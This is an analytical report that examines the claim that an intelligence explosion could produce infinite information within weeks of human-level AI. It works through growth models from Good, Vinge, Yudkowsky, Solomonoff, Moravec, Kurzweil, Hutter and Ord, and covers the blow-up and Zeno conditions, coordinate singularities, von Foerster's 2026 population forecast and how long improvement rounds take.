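# Whether an intelligence explosion could produce infinite information within weeks of human-level AI

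## The claim and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The idea dates from the 1960s. Most writers who take it seriously have in mind a finite process, in which machines become far better than people at intellectual work, perhaps very quickly, and eventually reach some limit. In the strongest form of the idea, machines with human-level intelligence would speed up their own improvement so sharply that they would generate infinite information within weeks. Human-level here means able to do intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled humans.

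The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably do the same, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He guessed that computers would reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but still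 expected an ultraintelligent machine to need a very large number of parts working in parallel (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added a timetable in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He argued that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if's" in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would bring a similar jump, and part of the resulting progress would be the creation of even more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge called this the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the world stop working.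 He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterward, and offered only an analogy to the rise of humankind among the animals.

Neither man wrote about infinite information. Both described a runaway process driven by machines that already surpass people, whereas the period in this claim begins earlier, when machines only match people.

### The five premises

The claim is that AI systems will produce an infinite amount of new information within weeks of human-level AI arriving. Five separate things must be true for this to happen.

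1. AI research by AI feeds back on itself strongly enough for growth to reach infinity on a definite, finite date. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity.
2. The cycle of improvement starts fast enough for that date to fall within weeks.
3. Faster processing yields new information and not merely more output.
4. Whatever the machines need from the outside world, such as measurements, experimental results or better chips, arrives fast enough.
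5. Physics leaves room for all of this.

One might hope to soften the premise about growth and keep the conclusion, but the arithmetic does not allow it. A machine that never puts out more than some fixed number of bits per second, however large, puts out at most 604,800 times that number in a week, which is a finite amount. So an infinite total within weeks needs an output rate that climbs past every fixed level before the weeks are up. (Even that is not sufficient. A total that follows the curve C − √(T − t) is growing infinitely fast at time T, and at that moment it has only reached C.)

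Some feedback already exists. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists early cases in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. The claim needs feedback of a very particular strength, but that strength alone doesn't determine how long the explosion would take. If each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series takes twice as long as the first round. That is four years if the first round takes two years, or four weeks if it takes two weeks. Whether the explosion could happen "within weeks" therefore depends almost entirely on how long the early rounds take.

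The claim also assumes that greater speed would produce more information, which Vinge gave a reason to doubt. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that would also think better, and he asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. Hutter (2012) makes a related point in *Can Intelligence Explode?* using a simulated society. If its inhabitants and their surroundings all speed up by the same factor, nothing changes for them, except that the outside world, if they can see it, seems to slow down. A speed explosion, meaning a rapid rise in how fast machines compute, therefore need not make anyone more intelligent.

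Hutter also considers a thinker that speeds up while its environment does not. It has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per unit of thinking. He suspects, but is not certain, that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. This possible limit is the worry behind the premise about the outside world. The premise would be trivially true if the machines needed nothing from outside, so how much it matters depends on how far they can get by thinking alone.

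The claim requires an infinite amount of information to exist physically, even if each piece exists only briefly. Machines could avoid storing it all by discarding results as they went, but they would still have to carry out infinitely many computational steps in a few weeks.

### What "infinite" could mean

Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished two kinds of infinity. A potential infinity is a process that never has to stop. Someone counting upwards, for example, can always add one more, but at any moment has counted only finitely many numbers. An actual infinity is a completed infinite amount, such as the set of all counting numbers.

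Most kinds of growth are at best potentially infinite. A quantity that doubles every year forever eventually passes any given level, but it is finite on every date. Ord describes growth that eventually overtakes every such exponential and still never becomes infinite on any date, because there is always more room for improvement. A finite-time singularity fits the endless process into a finite period. The quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so it cannot have a finite value on that date.

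Some completed infinities are harmless, and Ord gives an example. Engineers rate a system by its mean time between failures. If the system improves until, on some date, it stops making mistakes, this measure goes to infinity, though the only change is that the system now gets every answer right. The infinity comes from dividing by zero failures. Counting bits involves no such division, so an infinite amount of information cannot be harmless for the same reason.

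"Infinite information" can then mean three things:

- Literally infinite. By some date within those few weeks, the machines have produced more information than any finite number of bits.
- Growing without any ceiling. The total is finite on every date, and no level exists that it will never pass.
- Finite but very large. The total is enormous by human standards and levels off somewhere.

Only the literal reading needs all five premises at full strength. Growth without a ceiling does not require a finite-time singularity, but it is hard to reconcile with "within weeks". A potential infinity is never complete, so although the growth could begin within weeks, the amount produced by then would be finite. Such growth also needs an endless supply of things to find out. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a case in which the universe has only finite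 complexity and therefore a finite number of useful facts, each harder to find than the last. Knowledge would then rise along an S-shaped curve and level off. But he thinks an upper limit on knowledge or culture is less obvious than one on the use of physical resources.

The claim requires the weakest assumptions if "infinite" is read as "very large but finite". Feedback must be strong for a while, the process must start quickly, the output must be useful, and the AI must have enough contact with the world. Physical limits need only be far above the present level. This version of the claim is vague until someone gives a number for "very large".

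### Who has claimed what

Much of the confusion comes from the word "singularity", which in mathematics often marks a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg found nine meanings of the technological kind in the literature. Five of them describe patterns of growth:

- accelerating change;
- technology that improves itself;
- the intelligence explosion;
- a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes;
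- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow.

Three more are the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and a transition to a new form of organisation. The ninth is "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find this plausible. The one possible exception he names is Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, which concerns the end of a collapsing universe. He also complains that readers who assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one feel free to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

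Hutter defines a singularity strictly, as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. He distinguishes an "intelligence singularity" (infinite intelligence in finite time) from an intelligence explosion, which only has to go far beyond the human level. But he expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict sense. He argues that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best computer matter allows would reasonably approximate one, which is what this report calls the finite reading.

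Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone in the field believes that the quantity in these models will really go to infinity. Modellers typically expect the equations to stop matching reality before the date when the quantity would become infinite. Sandberg quotes some growth economists who reject any model that yields infinite knowledge in finite time. He thinks this excludes too many models, since a model can describe growth well for a period and fail later.

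The earlier popularisers disown the infinity too. In a 1998 email debate about Vinge's idea, organised by the economist Robin Hanson, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and the progress it brings would be harder to understand than past advances (Hanson, 1998, *Singularity: Vinge responds*). In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a singularity as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He also allowed for a "hard takeoff", a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours, so he accepted a timescale even shorter than weeks without claiming infinity. Ray Kurzweil, whose books made the singularity famous, replied to a critic in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He likens the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past,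 and concludes that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He also grants the critic's point that exponential growth is smooth and continuous.

No source found for this report asserts the whole claim in earnest. The nearest is *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky 1996), a message to the Extropians mailing list in November 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson had objected that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied with Moore's Law, the tendency of computing power to double about every two years. He argued that once computers do the research, each doubling takes two years of their own time, which is less and less calendar time as they speed up, and so computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". This is a literal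 infinity on a finite date, but it is of computing power rather than information, and it takes four years rather than weeks. The reply also seems to leave Hanson's objection largely unanswered, since it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research time as the last. Ord points out that Moore's Law has in fact needed growing amounts of labour to keep going.

Three years later, in *Whose fault are the infinities?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the same circle whether he had been the first to suggest that the function "may actually go to infinity". He probably was not, because Ord credits the same halving series to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In a later paper, Yudkowsky restated Good's thesis as the finite claim that a process could end up "vastly exceeding human intelligence".

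Singularity Weblog's *A Mathematical Proof of the Singularity*, an article written at least partly as a joke, predicts an infinity of ideas rather than of computing power. It argues that the number of possible inventions is infinite and the gaps between inventions keep shrinking, so after some finite time T everything will exist, including all possible books, infinitely many cat memes and the flying car. The argument has a flaw that also matters for serious versions. Infinitely many inventions could arrive by time T without including every possible invention, just as a machine that printed every even number would print infinitely many numbers but no odd ones.

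The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of unlimited knowledge, but he gives no date for it. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he asks whether progress must end, in catastrophe or in some sort of completion, or is unbounded. He answers that it is unbounded, according to Brain Pickings' *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The title refers to the possibility of unlimited growth of knowledge, according to the reader's notes in sive.rs' *The Beginning of Infinity*. Those notes also record the principle behind his optimism, which is that if the laws of physics permit something, only not knowing how can stop it from being technologically possible. Deutsch bases his confidence on people's inventiveness. In his view, the potential for unlimited creativity has arisen only once, through a process that began in the Enlightenment, according to Berry's (2011) review of the book.

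This is a potential infinity in the sense above, because the stock of knowledge is finite on every date but there is always more to come. The host who introduced him in a 2011 KERA radio interview described his hope that scientific knowledge could keep growing for as long as the universe lasts. Someone could accept this and still expect only a modest amount of new knowledge in the first few weeks after human-level AI.

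## How a growth curve can reach infinity on a finite date

Yudkowsky's 1996 series is the simplest example of growth that reaches infinity on a definite date. In it, once human-level AI systems do the research, successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter, who quotes the series, notes that if the argument holds, Moore's Law predicts its own breakdown through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

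Hanson had objected that research gets harder as it goes along. The series can include this by assuming that each doubling needs g times as much research as the last. Since the machines doing the research have also doubled in speed, each doubling takes g/2 times as long as the last. If g is 1.5, the doublings take 24 months, 18 months, 13.5 months and so on, and infinity arrives after eight years instead of four. If g is 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential, with no infinite date. If g is above 2, progress slows down. The argument therefore still gives a finite date when research gets harder, provided that g is below 2.

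### The power law behind the series

The usual equation for this kind of feedback is dA/dt = kA^r. A is some measure of the machines' capability, dA/dt is how fast A rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. Doubling A makes it grow twice as fast if r is 1 and four times as fast if r is 2.

With r = 1 the solution is the ordinary exponential, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. Every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings take forever and A is finite on every date. With r above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That factor is less than 1, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, just as they do in Yudkowsky's series. Solving the equation gives the date of the infinity:

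t* = 1 / ((r − 1) · k · A₀^(r−1))

If k and A₀ are both 1 and time runs in years, infinity comes after 1 year when r is 2, after 10 years when r is 1.1, and after 100 years when r is 1.01. Any excess over 1 is enough, but a small excess means a long wait. Yudkowsky's doublings all lie on the curve A = 4/(4 − t), which is the case r = 2. Hanson's difficulty factor lowers the exponent to 2 − log₂g. (The series also makes the machines wait for a whole doubling before they benefit from any of it. If every small gain speeds them up at once, infinity arrives after about 2.9 years.)

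Why would r be above 1? Ord gets such an exponent out of a theory in which explosive growth is supposed to be hard, the economist Charles Jones's account of how research drives growth. In that theory

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 and allows for ideas that get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, A cannot keep up even exponential growth.

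Recent models replace the human researchers with software. Let A now be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. The research workforce is then L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β. With C held constant, A reaches infinity on a finite date if λ is larger than β, which has to be determined by measurement. Ord adds that the software's efficiency explodes, and so does the amount of labour it can do. The equation does not imply that any single system becomes more intelligent.

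Some growth economists have tried to settle the value of the exponent r without measuring anything. They rule out infinite knowledge in finite time, which excludes any r above 1. Sandberg reports that they also require knowledge to shrink to zero only in the infinite past. This excludes any r below 1, because knowledge would then start from zero on a definite date, and so leaves only r = 1. But we can learn little from this argument about how existing knowledge affects the pace of research over a few decades.

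### A model with money in it

The halving series has an older and fuller relative. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put spending into the loop as well as research. His model has two moving quantities. One is c, the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, which starts at 1. The other is x, the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. They obey two equations:

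dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the equation for c, the community grows as fast as new artificial members are bought. R is the rate of spending, and R = 1 means a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the equation for x, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists working on it. Solomonoff set the constant A in this equation to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years.

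The two equations combine in a few lines. Differentiating the equation for c gives d²c/dt² = R·dx/dt, and since dx/dt = Acx, the right-hand side equals Ac·dc/dt. Integrating once gives dc/dt = Ac²/2 plus a constant. At the start c is 1 and dc/dt is R, which fixes the constant, and so

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large the c² term swamps the rest, and the model behaves like the power law with r = 2. It reaches infinity for any positive R. The dates that he printed are slightly off, and Sandberg repeats them, but direct integration of the same equation gives these:

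| R | Years to infinity, as printed | Years to infinity, by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

The error is about a tenth of a year each time and doesn't affect the argument. The wait changes proportionally much less than spending does, so a hundredfold cut makes it less than five times as long. Likewise, to bring the date within four weeks of the start, R would have to rise to about 4,800, which means buying the equivalent of thirteen computer science communities a day at the starting prices.

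Solomonoff took R = 0.1 as his realistic case. He expected that in about forty years, around 2025, ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars, and he imagined spending ten million a year on them. With these numbers, the community takes 5.3 years to double. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, and all further growth happens in the last six weeks. A hyperbola (the curve the power law gives when r is above 1) always concentrates its growth at the end, which is one way a claim about "weeks" can arise even when the whole process takes a decade.

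Solomonoff did not believe the last six weeks of the curve. Infinities like this one, he wrote, usually show that the equations stop being valid near the infinite point. He thought the weak assumption was the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had repeatedly needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technology coming to cut the cost by several more factors of ten, but for anything further he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". So he claimed a growth factor of at least 100 in eleven years, and remarked that infinity was "a bit high". In his model, that hundredfold growth requires a dollar to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start. This is roughly within the range he thought he could see, but no list of coming technologies could cover the rest of the curve.

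### The narrow gap below infinity

Between 1999 and 2003, the roboticist Hans Moravec took up the question again, partly in discussion with Vinge and Kurzweil. The three found that very small changes to the equations determine whether the curve reaches infinity on a finite date.

Moravec assumed that each unit of what he called world knowledge, X, multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so that speed is e^X. If a fixed number of people do all the work unaided, knowledge grows at a constant rate and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. If computers produce the knowledge, it grows at a rate set by their speed, so dX/dt = e^X. Sandberg gives the solution as X = ln(1/τ), where τ is the time left until X becomes infinite. Adding human work changes the early part of the curve, but X still becomes infinite on a finite date.

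This is one of the few models in which knowledge itself becomes infinite, and it does so very slowly. With time measured in years, X is 0 one year before the date and 17 one second before it. Computers are by then about 30 million times faster than they were a year earlier, but an infinite amount of knowledge must still be gained in ever smaller fractions of the final second. "Infinite information" would be literally true only if the equation held through all of those fractions.

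Moravec came to think that the exponential link between knowledge and speed was far too optimistic, and he tried weaker ones. Sandberg gives a pair that shows how fine the line is:

- dX/dt = X(1 + ln X) has the solution X = exp(e^t − 1). This is a double exponential, an exponential of an exponential. It is finite on every date.
- dX/dt = X(1 + (ln X)²) has the solution X = exp(tan t), which is infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

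A quantity y that grows at the rate y(1 + ln y) follows a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, so that the rate is y(1 + (ln y)²), y reaches infinity at a finite date. Both curves start at 1 when t = 0. At t = 1 the double exponential is ahead, at 5.6 against 4.7, so someone comparing the two values would probably guess wrong about which curve reaches infinity. The second curve becomes infinite at about t = 1.57, when the double exponential is at about 45.

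Kurzweil favored a growth curve that stays finite at every date. He argued that it is hard to justify knowledge growing at a rate proportional to its own size raised to a power above 1. He thought one could justify a logarithmic factor, and gave the example of a network. If the number of users doubles, each user gains only a little, perhaps in proportion to the logarithm of the total, but twice as many people benefit. The value of a network of n users is then n log n, and growth of that form gives a double exponential. Other people have valued networks at n², which would give a singularity. Kurzweil thought data might support a double exponential, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because he found infinite information unlikely. He gave the same reason in his 2005 book. *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) points out that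 he derived formulas in the book that can reach infinity, then dropped them because he could not easily picture unlimited knowledge in a world whose matter and energy seem limited.

That may well be right about the world, but it is a reason to expect the equations to fail at some point, not a reason to prefer one over another before then. Kurzweil's earlier model stayed finite because it assumed that computing resources grow exponentially regardless of how much knowledge there is. Sandberg observes that the same model would have a finite-time singularity if knowledge contributed even a little to those resources.

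Nagy and colleagues examined six long-run trends in information storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they rejected plain exponential growth in favour of something faster, and in most of them a hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential. This is evidence that growth rates have increased in the technologies the argument depends on. It is much weaker evidence for an infinite date, because a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date can stay close to one that never does for a long time.

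Ord gives a general test for growth of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that stays positive. Growing by a small amount dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time to grow from A₀ to infinity, which is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

When f(A) is A log A, the nth doubling of A takes a time proportional to 1/n. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows very slowly (it needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10) but without limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. When f(A) is A(log A)², the nth doubling takes a time proportional to 1/n², and those times add up to a finite total. There are infinitely many cases between these two. For instance, A log A log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which still doesn't reach infinity on a finite date. Ord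 thinks that A log A could describe a real research community, if each of A researchers contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. Kurzweil's network has the same form.

In these continuous equations, growth can outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite, but only in a narrow range of cases. That range becomes much wider once the model includes the time that improvements take.

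### When improvement comes in rounds

All the differential equations above assume that a gain in capability takes effect at once. In reality, a person or machine must first design a better chip, train a better model or rewrite the software around it, and only then can the improved system start on the next improvement. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. At a distance of 30 metres, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps can be ignored for most purposes, but they determine whether growth can reach infinity on a finite date.

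The argument first counts rounds without considering how long each one takes. Let Aₙ be the capability after n rounds, and let each round add a finite amount that depends on the current level. After any finite number of rounds, capability is a finite starting level plus finitely many finite gains, so it is finite however fast the gains grow. Suppose, for example, that each round adds Aₙ². The continuous version, dA/dt = A², starting from 1, reaches infinity after one unit of time. In rounds, the same rule gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and later values grow even faster but are all finite.

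Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round, meaning how long that full round of AI improving AI takes. If every round takes at least an hour, at most 672 rounds fit into four weeks, and the capability at the end of them is finite. With a minimum of a second or a nanosecond, more rounds fit, but their number is still finite, and so is the capability they produce.

A singularity needs generation times that shrink towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, and only finitely many generations finish before any given date. If they take ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, infinitely many finish within a year. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone can complete infinitely many steps.

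Infinitely many rounds are not sufficient either, because the gains could shrink too quickly. Gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than 1, however many rounds there are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that capability reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if the sum of the generation times converges and the sum of the gains diverges.

Two examples from Ord show that a small difference in how quickly the rounds shorten can determine whether there is a singularity. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the rounds shorten slightly too slowly. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit and adds only 1/n to A, yet there is a singularity because the rounds shorten just quickly enough.

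The theorem is a powerful objection to the literal reading of "infinite information", but it hardly affects the finite reading, because the process without a singularity is the more explosive one for practically any purpose. Starting from A = 1, that process reaches a number with 620 digits after four rounds and 2.1 units of time. The process with the singularity takes about 100 units of time to reach infinity, and halfway through that time, after roughly 10³⁰ rounds, A has grown by only about 70.

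A fixed delay prevents a singularity even if AI research is a smooth process of thousands of small, overlapping improvements rather than a sequence of separate rounds. Suppose the growth of A today depends on the level of A one month ago. During the first month, growth depends entirely on past levels that are already finite, so A is finite at the end of it. The same reasoning applies to every later month. Ord notes that an equation with a fixed delay can produce super-exponential growth but never a singularity.

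So the literal reading requires generation times with no minimum. The mathematics allows this, and it holds in the Yudkowsky series, where each round takes half as long as the last. Ord, however, thinks it highly unlikely that generation times in actual AI development can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software it runs in. But these loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so their gains will probably run out soon unless the slower parts also improve, which takes months or even decades.

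Suppose that no doubling in Yudkowsky's series can take less than a month. The first five doublings are unchanged, and after 46.5 months the machines are 32 times as fast. From then on their speed doubles once a month. If nothing else limits it, this exponential growth has no ceiling, but it never reaches infinity on a finite date. Speed would still multiply by about 4,000 in the following year, so the one-month minimum does little to weaken the claim that growth would be very large but finite.

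Ord sketches a similar course for a real intelligence explosion. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace that human research allows. It becomes super-exponential as AI takes over the research and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until it levels off near some limit on capability. A hyperbola might fit the super-exponential stretch very well, but it would stop fitting once generation times stopped falling.

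This also makes an explosion hard to recognise from its doubling time, the figure people usually watch. A system whose capability squares once a year would go from 2 to 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536. Its average doubling time would be twelve months in the first year, then six months, three months and six weeks. This looks just like Yudkowsky's series, but capability never reaches infinity because each squaring still takes a year. More generally, Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurements over a limited period can confirm a coming singularity or rule it out.

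### Infinities that depend on the scale

Sometimes a growth curve reaches infinity only because of the scale chosen to measure it. In an example from Hutter, the best possible way to play chess has an intelligence of 1, and the best program available at time t has intelligence t, so programs reach perfect play at t = 1 and stop improving. If the same programs are measured by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, a program at 0.9 scores 10, a program at 0.999 scores 1,000, and perfect play scores infinity. The new score has a finite-time singularity in the strict mathematical sense, even though the programs only got slightly better at chess. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a gain of 0.001 is tiny wherever it occurs.

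Hutter doesn't think this settles the question, because the real world is far richer than chess, and a natural scale of intelligence for it may have no upper limit. His own formal measure scores an agent from 0 to 1 by its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, so infinite intelligence is impossible by definition on that scale. He still allows that very small differences near the top might decide which agents survive or hold power.

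Ord makes the same point using mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when a system stops making mistakes. He connects this to the time horizon, a measure the research organisation METR uses to rate AI systems. A system's time horizon is roughly the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of any length, for the kinds of computer task in the test. It could still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning, and other systems could still do much harder things. Ord also doubts that this kind of infinity would contribute to an intelligence explosion, because an explosion needs speed and the infinite quantity here is a duration.

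Whether AI progress is exponential can depend on how it is measured. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same history of chess programs looks like steady progress on the rating scale and like exponential growth in the odds of winning. The choice of measure usually doesn't affect whether progress becomes infinite, because the logarithm of something that grows past every level also grows past every level. Only a scale that compresses an infinite range into a finite one, as the original chess scale does, can make the infinity disappear. Ord calls infinities that vanish like this coordinate singularities, a term from physics. The standard example is the edge of a black hole, where the first equations gave infinite values that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

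The quantity that becomes infinite differs between models. In Yudkowsky's series it is computing speed, in Solomonoff's model it is the number of artificial computer scientists and the computing power that a dollar buys, and in the models based on Jones it is software efficiency. None of these is an amount of new information. Ord remarks that even unlimited computing might leave AI systems no better than people in subjects that have no clean method for scoring an answer.

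### The population forecast for November 2026

Perhaps the best-known hyperbola ever fitted to real data reached its infinite date on 13 November 2026. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* with that date as its title. On it, they wrote, the human population would approach infinity if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. They had fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, recounts, and found that growth itself was accelerating. Their formula was

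N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left. This is the power law with r almost exactly 2, so the population doubles in roughly half of the time that remains. By the formula, the doubling time should have been about five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025.

Von Foerster's group supposed that people who can communicate work together against nature, so a larger population does better per head. The economist Michael Kremer later made the idea more definite. In his version, as Sandberg describes it, more people produce more inventions, better technology feeds more people, and population grows at a rate proportional to its square. Replacing people with AI systems and food with computing power gives nearly the same loop as Solomonoff's model of an intelligence explosion.

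The forecast did well for a while, and the world's population even ran ahead of it. A bibliography on the website of Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University lists a 1987 item from *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For the beginning of 1993 the formula gives about 5.5 billion people, close to the true figure. For the beginning of 2026 it gives about 200 billion, when the true figure was a little over 8 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the forecast began to fail around 1993, while Sandberg says 1970. They may be using different tests, since the annual growth rate stopped rising in the late 1960s but the total population stayed near the curve for another two decades.

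Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that the growth stopped because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility von Foerster had not allowed for. A shortage of food or space was not the cause. The loop had depended on people having more children when they had more resources, and that link broke. The AI loop depends on people putting each improvement straight back into more AI research, and they could choose to break that link too. Hutter considers disinclination the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, although he does not think it very likely.

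Von Foerster does not seem to have believed that the population would become infinite, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, a news report from 1960, said so. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was his birthday, and the paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, remembers it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek argument for curbing population growth before the planet's limits did. Rocha thinks von Foerster's wider point was that extrapolation from past data fails in systems that adapt and regulate themselves. Nagy and colleagues similarly argue that a good hyperbolic fit is a sign that a system must change its behaviour before the date when the curve reaches infinity, and they want people to take such dates seriously for that reason.

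A curve's fit to past data doesn't show how long before the predicted date growth will depart from the curve, or how large the quantity will be by then. Von Foerster's curve matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates when he published it, 66 years before the date it predicted. It failed about halfway through those 66 years, before the population had doubled again.

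## Whether the improvement cycle could run in weeks

If each doubling of the machines' capability takes half as long as the one before, an explosion that finishes in four weeks needs a first doubling of two weeks. The rest of the schedule follows:

| Doublings completed | Capability (start = 1) | Time left | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 days | 42 hours |
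| 5 | 32 | 21 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 39 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 21 | 2.1 million | 1.2 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

With less than a day left, the machines are only 32 times as capable as they were at the start. After 21 doublings they are about two million times as capable, and the rest of the growth, up to infinity, has to happen in the remaining 1.2 seconds.

The schedule requires capability to double within two weeks of human-level AI arriving, which is much faster than it doubles now. A full round of improvement includes having an idea, testing it, building the better system and putting that system to work. Later in the schedule, all of this has to happen within hours, and eventually in less than a second.

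### How long a round takes

A common measure of progress in AI software is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates of how fast it grows. Better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a doubling about every nine months. Another estimate is that efficiency in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, triples every year, or doubles every 7.6 months. The highest estimate, for the whole process of making a model, is a tenfold gain every year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

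A two-week doubling would be about eight times faster than the highest of these estimates and sixteen times faster than the pretraining estimate. Such a large speedup is conceivable because a company with one AI system that matches a human researcher can run many copies of it. AI also already helps with the work and will help more before it matches people, so progress may already be much faster by the time human-level AI arrives.

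The later rounds are much harder to fit into weeks. An AI agent can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep notes, but that loop alone would probably soon run out of improvements. Among the slower loops in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, takes decades.

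Steps that AI cannot speed up also limit how much faster the whole cycle can become. Thorstad (2022) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can be made faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. The same holds for a round of AI improvement. Suppose a round takes six months today and AI reduces nine-tenths of that time to nothing. The remaining tenth still takes 18 days, so only one full round fits into four weeks.

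AI could shorten the training run itself, since efficiency gains make training faster. If each generation could keep speeding up the training of the next, generation times would keep falling, but Ord expects them to reach some minimum. With a fixed stock of chips, developers can use a doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time. The four-week schedule needs both better models and shorter runs, so part of every gain would have to be used to shorten training rather than improve the model.

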